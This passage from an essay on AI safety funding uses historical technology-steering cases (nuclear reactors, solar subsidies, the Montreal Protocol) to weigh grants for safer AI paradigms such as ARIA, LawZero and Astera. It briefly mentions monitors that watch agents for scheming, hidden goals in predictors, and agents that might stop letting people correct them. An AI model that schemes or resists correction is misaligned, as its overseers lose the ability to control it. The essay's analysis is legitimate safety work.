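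The US government spent heavily on nuclear research. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the Second World War and about 10% by the early 1960s. Roughly 40% of the commission's research money went to power reactors. The government also limited the industry's liability for accidents, a subsidy that through 2005 may have been worth at least as much as the commission's entire civilian reactor research budget from 1954 to 1972. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold plants at fixed prices and took losses to win early customers, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict.

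Light-water reactors now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) argues that the industry became locked in to this technology, which experts considered inferior, largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily. The lock-in was never complete, since Canada kept its own heavy-water design. The U.S. Navy had unintentionally steered the industry toward light water by choosing a reactor that fit inside a submarine. An army that bought many AI agents early could have a similar effect on AI if it chose them for speed or secrecy.

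#### A research program: Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year program to build computers for AI, at a cost of about ¥54 billion, or $400 million. It chose logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules that people write down. The researchers built working parallel machines, but hardly anyone bought them. Ordinary computers had millions of buyers and improved so quickly that specialized machines lost their advantage. When the program ended, the ministry gave the software away.

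The program might have done more damage if it had succeeded. Its machines were poorly suited to neural networks, as Hooker (2020) points out in *The Hardware Lottery*, so success would have entrenched an approach that later lost. The program also alarmed other governments. The United States responded with its Strategic Computing program, which spent about $1 billion over a decade, and Britain with the £350 million Alvey program. These responses belong in *c* in the decision rule.

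#### Subsidized demand: solar panels

From 2000, Germany guaranteed anyone who installed solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for their electricity for 20 years, more than three times what households paid for power. The guaranteed price for new installations fell each year, which pushed manufacturers to cut costs. By 2012 the promised payments came to roughly €100 billion, which electricity customers covered through their bills.

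Each doubling of the total number of solar panels ever installed has lowered their price by about a fifth. Solar capacity worldwide grew from roughly 1 gigawatt in 2000 to 1,000 in 2022, which is ten doublings. At that rate the price should have fallen by 89%, and it fell by more. Much of the manufacturing moved to China, where companies built huge factories to serve German and other European buyers.

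Germany supported solar power by paying for the electricity panels produced, which a meter can measure, so it didn't have to know which company or kind of panel would win. It kept paying long enough for companies to build factories. Solar power is now cheap almost everywhere, though so far it has mostly added to fossil fuels instead of replacing them.

#### A ban with a substitute: the Montreal Protocol

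Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were common in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade, and later amendments required rich countries to stop almost completely by 1996. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund has paid poorer countries more than $4 billion to switch to substitutes. The treaty has eliminated about 99% of the controlled chemicals.

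The threat of a ban helped to produce the substitutes often credited with this success. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely. However, chemists already knew roughly which molecules might work, and a refrigerator does the same job with either chemical. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so countries agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

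Cheating was also detectable. After 2012, air samples showed unexpected new emissions of one banned CFC. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after they published their findings.

#### A required safe variant: the Asilomar bacteria

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that moved genes between species. The following February, at the Asilomar conference center in California, biologists agreed to resume under precautions that depended on the risk. For some experiments they wanted bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss's group in Alabama spent about a year making one such strain, χ1776, which needed nutrients missing from the human gut. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) required grant recipients to use such strains for certain experiments. No more than one in 100 million of the bacteria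 were supposed to survive outside the laboratory.

Laboratories complied, although χ1776 was hard to grow. As evidence built up that the experiments were safer than people had feared, the NIH relaxed its rules, and by the early 1980s most researchers had gone back to more convenient strains. Abandoning the safe variant did no harm, because the danger had been overestimated, but it suggests a low *s* for any safety feature that users find annoying.

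### When a temporary push is enough

Germany and the Atomic Energy Commission each funded a technology for years. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) examines whether a funder can ever stop. In its model, scientists choose each year whether to improve a clean technology or a dirty one, based on which is more profitable. A larger market and a more advanced starting point draw them to the leading technology, while higher prices draw them to the one that is behind. If the two technologies are good substitutes, the first two effects outweigh the third, and research keeps going to the leader. The dirty technology starts ahead, so without intervention the result is environmental disaster.

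A subsidy can move scientists to the clean technology until it catches up, after which they keep working on it without the subsidy. This works only if buyers switch easily between the clean and dirty options, which is measured by ε, the elasticity of substitution. If ε is 3, making the clean option 1% cheaper relative to the dirty one raises its relative use by about 3%. A temporary subsidy can prevent disaster if ε is at least 1 / (1 − α), where α is the share of production costs that goes to machines. With the model's value of one third for α, the threshold is 1.5. Below it, the dirty technology keeps growing even after all research has moved to the clean one, so the intervention has to be permanent.

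Delaying support for a clean technology lengthens the time it needs to catch up with a dirty one. In a numerical example from Acemoglu and colleagues, research improves a technology by 2% a year. A clean technology half as advanced as the dirty one would need about 35 years to catch up, even if all research on the dirty one stopped. Ten years of delay would raise that to 45. In one scenario, they find that waiting ten years does as much harm as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption. They also recommend taxing pollution while subsidizing clean research, because a tax large enough to both curb pollution and redirect research would be wasteful.

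*Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews good evidence that inventors respond to energy prices. Air conditioner makers, for example, worked on lowering the purchase price while energy was cheap and on saving energy after oil prices rose.

In one variation of the model, clean research can only reduce the pollution from existing machines, not replace them, so the subsidy has to continue forever. A monitor attached to a language-model agent similarly reduces the risks of an existing technology without replacing it. Monitors may be the best thing to fund, but a funder should expect to keep paying for improvements as the agents change, unless a law requires them or customers start paying for them.

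### The hardware lottery

Computer chips also affect which AI ideas succeed. Hooker says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it beats its rivals because it suits the available hardware and software. Researchers had most of the algorithms neural networks needed by the late 1980s, but the networks lost for decades because ordinary processors were bad at the many simultaneous multiplications they require. Graphics chips, developed for video games, were good at these multiplications. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

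Nobody steered AI toward graphics chips. Gamers paid for the chips, and AI researchers later found a use for them. Deliberate attempts to steer which technology wins mostly failed because there weren't enough customers. For example, the company behind the Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the 1980s, went bankrupt after its military funding ended.

Hooker worries that specialized AI chips now make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. She cites capsule networks, an alternative image-recognition design, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard networks. When she wrote, a new chip took two or three years and $30–80 million to develop, and made economic sense only if people would use it for more than three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models, warning that chips optimized for transformers could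 hold back text diffusion, which produces a passage by repeatedly refining the whole text instead of adding one token at a time.

Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which helps create a market for it. However, Hooker notes that hardware based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years.

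Hardware is probably a smaller obstacle for these paradigms than it was for capsule networks. Bengio's predictor and LeCun's world models are large neural networks, as language models are, so they can use much of the same hardware. If Byrnes is right, a brain-like learner might need little hardware, so a chip designer could do little to keep it behind language models.

### What the successes had in common

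| Case | Early start | Close substitute | Committed buyer | Restraint on the incumbent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors | Yes | Yes, for other reactors | Navy, then utilities | No | Dominant |
| Fifth Generation | No, ordinary computers were far ahead | Weak | No | No | Little used |
| Solar panels | No | Partly | Yes, for 20 years | Weak | Cheap and widespread |
| CFC substitutes | No | Yes | Created by the ban | Strong | Near-total switch |
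| Weakened bacteria | Yes | Yes, but inconvenient | NIH grant conditions | Strong | Used until rules relaxed |

Five well-known cases show that an early start isn't essential, though they can't show which condition mattered most. CFCs had been in use for about half a century when the treaty restricted them. Starting late did require either a ban or around €100 billion. The one clear failure had neither a committed buyer nor any restrictions on the competing technology.

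#### Timing

It is late to replace language models as the leading paradigm because they have the customers, the trained engineers and most of the money. A funder who wants something else to lead is in the position of the government that faced a bill of 276. It is still early enough to influence choices that the industry hasn't made. For example, research on social drives could affect the first brain-like learner. Keeping the leading models' reasoning readable now should cost less than making it readable again after companies have rebuilt their products around latent reasoning.

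#### A close substitute

A pure predictor is a poor substitute for an agent that books flights or fixes programs, but a much better substitute for a chatbot that a doctor consults. An agent with readable reasoning is a close substitute for one without it, judging by how little accuracy DeepSeek lost by keeping its model to one language. By Acemoglu and colleagues' reasoning, a temporary push is most likely to work between close substitutes like these, as long as the performance gap stays small.

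#### A committed buyer

A health service could promise to buy forecasts from any non-agentic predictor that beat a set standard of accuracy, as Germany promised to buy solar power. The contract would be hard to write because no test yet shows that a predictor has no hidden goals, whereas a meter measures kilowatt-hours and the NIH could count surviving bacteria. A buyer could pay for accuracy and for the training method, which auditors can inspect, and hope that this produces a safe predictor. Spending on alternatives is still small compared with what companies spend on language models, so one large customer could make a big difference.

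#### Restraint on the incumbent

AI in 2026 is furthest from meeting this condition. In the catch-up calculation, the dirty technology did not improve for 35 years. If it had improved at 1% a year while the clean one improved at 2%, catching up would have taken about 70 years, and if both had improved at the same rate, the clean one would never have caught up. Language models are improving quickly, and much of that improvement comes from competing companies. Without some restraint on language models, an alternative would have to improve faster than they do, and they have the best-funded research program in the world.

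### Whether AI agents make switching cheaper

All five cases come from a time when people did the research. AI agents could now make switching technologies easier, because much of what keeps an old technology in use is code. Hooker describes how hard it is to write efficient software for unfamiliar chips, and agents could do a lot of that work. They could also rebuild the tools a new paradigm lacks and run its early experiments, so a small team might get much further than the Fifth Generation researchers did with the same number of people.

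The savings from agents are limited. Suppose that moving to a new paradigm costs $1 billion in engineering and $2 billion in computing. Agents that cut the engineering cost by 90% would lower the total from $3 billion to $2.1 billion, still far too much for most philanthropists. Chips would still take years to design and manufacture. Developers of the incumbent paradigm can use agents too. If agents make research on both paradigms ten times faster, the gap between them, measured in years of research at the old pace, stays the same.

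Easier switching also makes it easier to move away from safer architectures. If agents can move a company from language models to a safer predictor in six months, they can move it to a brain-like learner just as quickly once someone publishes the algorithm. The same agents could add a planner to the predictor in an afternoon. A funder who raises Δq because agents make switching easier should lower *s* for the same reason.

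## Public and philanthropic funding for safer alternatives

Germany committed roughly €100 billion to solar power. Nobody has offered a comparable sum for a safer AI paradigm, but three programs have each raised between about $80 million and a little over $1 billion for different kinds of AI or for tools to keep AI safe. The programs are based on different theories of what would help, and one program could make matters worse.

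### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research for the British government, started Safeguarded AI in mid-2024 and has backed it with £59 million (roughly $80 million). The program's first director, David Dalrymple, was the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposed checking an AI's behavior against a world model and a written specification. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in industry under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

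The program had three technical areas. One would create languages for describing world models and specifications, and software for storing and checking proofs. Another would train AI to use them. The third would test the results on problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. According to its *Safeguarded AI* project list, ARIA funded 22 teams for the theory alone and asked them for a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. One application team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains.

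ARIA planned to give the whole machine-learning budget, £18 million, to one nonprofit with strong governance and security. It offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, but cancelled the award shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple describes the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary models would soon gain the abilities the program needed "by default." He told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized this was an option, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

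Later evidence mostly supports Dalrymple's forecast. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The test involved ordinary programming rather than mathematical proof, but it shows the kind of progress Dalrymple was counting on.

ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools. The tools become more useful as language models improve, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Someone who tries each prime number in turn needs 23 divisions to find the factors of 8,051, but only one multiplication to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, a small, trusted checker can confirm a proof from an untrusted AI.

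Two other assumptions behind the program failed. ARIA had thought that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but it now calls that hypothesis false on its *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA therefore cancelled its second round of applications in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity, though it let the existing industrial projects finish.

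The main precedent is HACMS, a program at the US military research agency DARPA. Its researchers proved that certain software components were free of whole classes of errors, and the components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But such proofs took a lot of human work, which grew quickly with the size of the system. ARIA is testing whether AI can do most of that work. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

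By late 2026 ARIA had funded eight cybersecurity projects, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, and was inviting more teams to apply. Its *Funding opportunities* page lists a £20 million call offering three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. The whole program ends in late 2027, so its most useful results may still be to come.

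The program now focuses more on funding a way to check AI's work than on funding a different kind of AI, so its success depends much less on which paradigm leads. But it also relies more on language models, and Ammann lists whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question. A model that can't fake a proof could still help write a specification that leaves something out. Ammann's answer is to build interfaces that let people examine specifications closely.

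The tools could also speed up AI development in general. ARIA intends to release them as open source, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train models on them, since a proof checker is harder to cheat than an ordinary programming test. He calls this a win-win. In the decision rule, better training counts as a safety benefit, but any added capability belongs in *c*.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with 15 employees and about $30 million. The money funds work on Scientist AI, Bengio's non-agentic predictor. Donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization associated with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Bengio expected the funding to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

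A Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms brought the total to more than $35 million that August (LawZero, 2025). Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero didn't disclose the amount. The difference between the two totals suggests it was a few million dollars.

Governments have since promised far more. In February 2026 Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). That September, according to LawZero (2026), they committed up to C$300 million (roughly US$215 million). This is about six times everything LawZero had raised before, though it may receive less than the full amount.

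The new money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Two months earlier, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and testing parts of Scientist AI, as LawZero (2026) announced in July.

LawZero became a nonprofit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure, but governments may now supply about 85% of its funding. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented the investment as a way to strengthen "sovereign AI capacity" as well as safety. Those aims could conflict. A government that wanted a national AI system might be disappointed if the safest design turned out to be a modest monitor for other companies' agents.

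The September commitment is too recent to have produced much, and in November LawZero still listed no results from a trained predictor. Even the full C$300 million is well short of the billions that a frontier-scale version would cost. It should be plenty for a first monitor and a smaller version that shows clearly whether the approach works.

### The Astera Institute

Astera has the largest budget of the three and the most worrying plan. In February 2026 its cofounder Jed McCaleb announced that Dileep George, a researcher from Google DeepMind, would lead its work on brain-inspired AGI, and promised over $1 billion over the next decade (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Astera (2025) had already promised more than $600 million over a decade for a neuroscience program under Doris Tsao, known for research on how the brain recognizes faces. Neither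 announcement makes clear whether the $1 billion includes the $600 million.

McCaleb argues that companies put so much money into scaling transformers that the field could get stuck on one approach. Brains learn continuously, from few examples, and can plan far ahead. Tsao's group will try to work out how the brain builds its internal model of the world, first by recording neural activity and then by writing patterns into the brain to test the theory. George's group will try to build AI with abilities similar to the brain's.

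McCaleb gives safety as one reason for favoring brain-inspired systems. He points out that nobody knows how to keep current systems' goals aligned in situations unlike their training, or how to explain their decisions reliably. He expects brain-inspired systems to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive."

That might make such systems easier to understand, but it gives little indication of what goals they would have. George's research problems include continuous learning, hierarchical memory and working out which action earned a rare reward, all of which belong to what Steven Byrnes calls the learning subsystem. The plan doesn't mention the innate drives behind guilt or compassion, which Byrnes wants researchers to understand first. Tsao's research may be less risky than George's because it is mainly about what the brain represents rather than how it learns. But she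 also hopes to find the rules the brain uses to create and combine its representations.

Astera plans to share this work openly. McCaleb thinks work distributed across the field is better for progress on AGI than "locking insights away." Openness is a good policy if it lets more people find safety problems, but it's close to the worst policy available if Byrnes is right about how cheap a brain-like learner would be.

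Byrnes works at Astera, where he was still a research fellow in late August 2026, according to his forum profile. Shapira's 2026 interview, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, introduces him as a safety researcher at the institute. So Astera funds both research on the cortex and the person who has argued most carefully that this research should come later. His employment there doesn't show that he approves of the larger program or can change it.

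Astera could, at little cost, fund research on the brain's social drives as well as its learning algorithms. Five percent of Astera's $1 billion is $50 million, or $5 million a year for a decade, which would support several laboratories. Astera could also publish the work on social drives immediately but review discoveries about learning algorithms before releasing them. This would weaken its commitment to open science, but only for the research where openness is most dangerous.

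### A day of AI investment

The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that AI investment that year was on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy. The smallest economies in that group produce roughly $450 billion a year, which would put AI investment at about $1.2 billion a day.

| Program | Total, in US dollars | Time the AI industry takes to invest as much |
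|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | About $80 million | About an hour and a half |
| LawZero, including the full government commitment | About $250 million | About 5 hours |
| Astera's AGI effort | Over $1 billion | About 19 hours |

All three programs, some of which will run for years, add up to about 26 hours of industry investment. The comparison is a little unfair because the industry figure includes data centers and many companies that don't build frontier models. If the leading laboratories accounted for a fifth of that figure, the three programs would equal about five and a half days of their spending. In both cases the gap is so large that a more precise figure wouldn't change what a funder should do.

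The same report also estimates that revenue from frontier models rose more than 400% in a year, which gives companies the money and the motive to keep improving them. No philanthropist can outspend these companies, so a grant has to fund work they aren't already funding.

### What a small grant can buy

The most direct use of public and philanthropic funding is to find out whether an idea works at all. HACMS showed that verified components could survive a determined attack. It didn't replace most of the world's software, but ARIA is building on its result a decade later. For a non-agentic predictor, the equivalent would be a small trained system that doesn't steer events even when it easily could.

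Grants also train people, who can move to whichever paradigm turns out to matter. In its first round, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gave £27 million to 60 research projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers. According to the Government of Canada (2025), a partner, the project also gives researchers more computing power than universities usually have and connects commercial projects with private investors. The project funds alignment research in general, much of which might not apply to a brain-like learner, but the researchers' skills probably would.

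Monitors are also cheap. The AI Safety Fund gave 11 recipients a little over $5 million in one round, and one of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors that watch AI agents for scheming without access to their internals, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A monitor doesn't need to outperform the agent at everything, so developers can build a helpful one without matching the leading laboratories' budgets.

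Finally, a grant can create an option to do something later without committing to it now. Suppose a full-scale predictor would cost $5 billion, has a 10% chance of working and would bring benefits worth $20 billion if it did. Building it immediately would lose $3 billion on average (0.1 × 20 − 5). If a $50 million test could first show whether the design works, a funder who built the predictor only after a good result would gain $1.45 billion on average (0.1 × (20 − 5) − 0.05).

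Real tests are sometimes wrong. If 80% of designs that work pass this test, but so do 20% of those that don't, the average gain falls to $250 million. If there is also only a one-in-five chance that anyone will supply the $5 billion after a good result, the average gain falls to about $10 million, even though the test is just as good. Anyone funding an early test should therefore start looking for the next funder before the results arrive.

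New donors face these choices too. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million over three to seven years to reduce the risks of advanced AI, according to *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026). That would cover the first test in the example but is far less than the full predictor would need.

### Questions to ask before paying

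- **Would someone else do it anyway?** ARIA supports only programs that are unlikely to succeed without it. Its machine-learning area seemed to meet that standard in 2024 but no longer did by late 2025, so a funder should ask this again every year.
- **What happens to the project if language models improve faster than expected?** Faster progress made ARIA's proof tools more useful and its planned machine-learning team redundant.
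- **Who will use the result?** LawZero needs companies to install its monitor, and a full-scale predictor needs a backer with billions.
- **Who else could use it?** For Astera, the funder should ask which discoveries would help a careless team build a capable learner, and who decides whether to publish them.
- **How much of the money is certain?** A program that hires for C$300 million and receives half may have to stop in the middle of its most expensive experiment.
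- **Who can end the program?** Dalrymple could recommend cancelling the award because ARIA had other uses for the money. A charity whose only project is a new paradigm would find that much harder.

### When to stop

The clearest sign that ARIA's planned funding was no longer worthwhile was that others were about to produce what it would have paid for. If a grant will take two years to deliver an ability that ordinary models will have in one, the money is wasted, however good the team is. Another sign was that the director no longer expected to find an applicant worth funding.

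This reasoning shouldn't lead funders to drop an alternative whenever language models get better. ARIA wanted its machine-learning team to supply an ability that an ordinary model can also supply. Bengio's predictor, however, is attractive because it has no goals, and greater capability doesn't give a language model that property. Funders would have a better reason to stop supporting LawZero's work if a small trained predictor steered events despite the safeguards, or if a finished monitor missed the same harmful actions as existing monitors.

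If George's group found a learning algorithm that clearly outperformed existing ones before anyone knew how to give it decent motives, Astera should stop publishing and perhaps stop scaling up the algorithm. Astera would need to agree on this rule beforehand, because the people involved would have the strongest reasons to continue at that point.

Stopping also meant that teams that had prepared for the £18 million award lost their chance at it, and researchers who see this happen may hesitate to apply again. In its current cybersecurity call, ARIA warns applicants that it may award nothing in a given quarterly review round, pause the call or close it early.

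## When a new paradigm adds a competitor instead of replacing the leader

People who fund a safer kind of AI usually hope it will replace language models, but it could instead become a second line of powerful AI that advances alongside them.

Suppose language models would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.2 and the alternative with probability 0.05. If the alternative replaces language models, the risk falls to 0.05. If both reach transformative capability and their dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the risk rises to 0.24. Creating the alternative then lowers the risk only if the chance that it replaces language models, instead of joining them, is more than about 21%. If the alternative's own risk is 0.15, still below that of language models, that chance must exceed about 71%.

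This is too pessimistic if a safe system that arrives first would help people control the other one. But it shows how the added risk, *c* in the decision rule, can outweigh a real safety advantage.

### Four ways an alternative can add risk

An alternative can bring new money and people into AI development. An investor who thinks language models are a dead end might have stayed out of AI until a brain-inspired startup appeared. Established companies may also speed up in response, much as other governments did when Japan announced its Fifth Generation program.

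Leading laboratories can also adopt ideas from the alternative. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google researchers invented and published. If a funder pays for a brain-like system with kind motives, a language-model company could copy its method of continuous learning and leave out the motives. The result might be more dangerous than either original, since it would combine a language model's knowledge with goals that keep changing after release.

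Developers are already combining designs from different paradigms. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the startup's newest world model as a transformer that takes in text, images, video and 3D scenes and generates what comes next.

Publishing a safe design can help other people build an unsafe one, because the part that makes a system safe is often separate from the part that makes it capable. A careless team could leave out a predictor's guardrail or a brain-like learner's social drives. If 20 teams copy a published design and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its safety features, the chance that all 20 keep them is only 36%.

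A second frontier also divides safety researchers. The 900 person-years of parallel work in Nate Soares's toy model would take a field of 100 people nine years. If the second paradigm needed another 900, the same people would need 18 years in total. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because some methods would carry over and a brain-like paradigm might attract neuroscientists who would never have worked on language models.

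### What happened with energy

The best-documented parallel is in energy. In *Energy transitions or additions?* (2019), the sociologists Richard York and Shannon Bell found that new energy sources have mostly added to old ones instead of replacing them. Coal supplied nearly half of the world's energy in 1900 and supplies about a quarter now, but people burn roughly eight times as much of it. In an earlier study, *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012), York found that in most countries over about 50 years, each unit of electricity from non-fossil sources displaced less than a tenth of a unit from fossil fuels.

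One reason new energy sources add to old ones instead of replacing them is that they depend on each other. Energy Geographies' *The Long Afterlives of Alternative Fuels* quotes the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, who argues that "everything expands together." For example, coal mines needed huge amounts of timber to hold up their tunnels. AI paradigms could support each other too. Language models already write code for researchers working on architectures they hope will replace language models, and a good world model could generate practice environments for language-model agents.

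Cheap energy also creates new uses for energy, and the same is probably true of cheap AI. If a non-agentic predictor made excellent forecasts, hospitals might buy it and keep their language-model agents for scheduling and billing.

The parallel is also weaker because the harm from coal depends on how much people burn, while an AI catastrophe might come from a single very capable system. One strong alternative could therefore add much more danger than many weak ones.

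Software can also disappear faster than power stations. In 2016 Google began replacing the statistical system behind Google Translate with a neural network. It had no reason to keep both, because the new system did the same job better, with no downside that users noticed. Energy Geographies uses a history of kerosene cooking between 1870 and 1950 to point out that energy sources also vary in how long they stay in use. A new paradigm could likewise replace language models in some jobs and leave them in place in others.

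York and Bell conclude that moving away from fossil fuels requires restricting them as well as growing renewable energy. A funder who only pays for an alternative to language models should therefore expect it to be used alongside them, unless it does the same jobs so well that customers choose to drop language models.

### Four companies with other plans

#### AMI Labs

Yann LeCun's company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It had originally sought about $586 million, Smith (2025) reported in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*.

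AMI Labs puts safety among its main aims and promises "controllable" systems. People would give these systems goals, and VentureBeat quotes LeCun as saying that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals." This would prevent an agent from inventing its own goals, but it could still pursue a badly written goal that someone gave it.

Much of AMI Labs' funding seems to be new to this kind of AI research, though its investors include Nvidia and Samsung, which also supply the language-model industry. Meta was turning toward more powerful language models when LeCun left, and his departure didn't make it abandon them. Meta isn't an investor in AMI Labs but planned a partnership with it, which could give Meta early access to the lab's ideas.

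AMI Labs plans to publish papers and release some of its software openly. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that researchers around LeCun posted new papers about his type of world model in late May 2026, including evidence that current versions are brittle. The company is more secretive about products. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even some partners and suppliers of world-model startups don't know exactly what the startups are planning, apparently because the startups fear rivals will copy them.

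#### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's company has moved furthest from language models. Its investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will use no pretraining or human data. Its system is supposed to discover everything through its own experience, perhaps including language. Such a system would lack the human habits and values that a language model absorbs from text, which Jan Leike and Steven Byrnes see as the main safety advantage of language models.

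Huang and Lin's announcement doesn't discuss safety, but Silver and Rich Sutton do in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to understand. They also argue that an agent could notice when it is upsetting people and change its behavior, and that developers could gradually correct a bad reward. Gradual correction works only while the agent lets people correct it, and Byrnes replied that the essay doesn't solve the problem of giving the agent good motives.

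Silver isn't trying to take customers from language models. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* quotes him saying that language, video and code "all are in good hands." But his company, Ineffable Intelligence, shares suppliers with the language-model industry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that it runs Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Google and Nvidia have also invested in the company, and $20 million of its $1.1 billion in funding came from a British government fund. Kahn reports that four of the six "cofounders" it added in September came from Google DeepMind.

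By the summer of 2026, Ineffable had released no papers, demonstrations or test results. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that Ineffable's first public result would most likely come around February 2028, with an 80% range from February 2027 to June 2030.

#### Flourish

Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded the company to build AI that uses much less electricity. i-SCOOP gives Flourish's target as 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop uses. When it raised the money, Flourish had no product or test results.

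Its laboratory will study cortical columns, the repeating circuits of the cortex. The company hopes for a breakthrough within five years and wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices before then. SiliconANGLE's account doesn't mention a safety plan, though the company may have one.

If Byrnes is right, this is the most worrying of the four projects. It combines research on the brain's learning algorithm with hardware that almost anyone could afford. It also brings in neuroscientists who would probably not have worked on language models, so most of its effort adds to AI research instead of drawing people away from language models.

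#### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, cofounded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. Its only goal and product is safe superintelligence, and it plans to advance safety and capability together, an approach it calls "scale in peace," according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). SSI didn't intend to sell anything soon, which could protect it from the pressure to release products early. But it published no research in its first two years, so outsiders couldn't check whether its methods were safe.

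智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion before it announced a partnership with Nvidia in July 2026, and that 33 people listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn. That is more than $200 million per listed employee. The partnership should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year, and Nvidia reportedly planned to invest another $5 billion.

The Decoder describes SSI as exploring approaches beyond language models. But in August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI's first product might be near. If that product is a language model, SSI will be another competitor within the leading paradigm, with a different motive.

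#### How much they take from language models

The four companies have raised about $9.6 billion, excluding Nvidia's reported $5 billion. That equals eight days of AI investment at the $1.2 billion a day estimated earlier. Even if all of it had come from language-model budgets, the leading companies would hardly have slowed down. Top researchers and the newest chips are scarcer than money, so the four may take a larger share of those, but established laboratories can hire replacements and chipmakers can expand production. The four are unlikely to displace language models by using up their resources, so they would have to build something that customers prefer.

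### OpenAI and Anthropic as earlier cases

OpenAI's founders also wanted to make AI safer. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman worried about one company controlling the most powerful AI. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In its founding announcement that December, OpenAI argued that the world would need a leading lab that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

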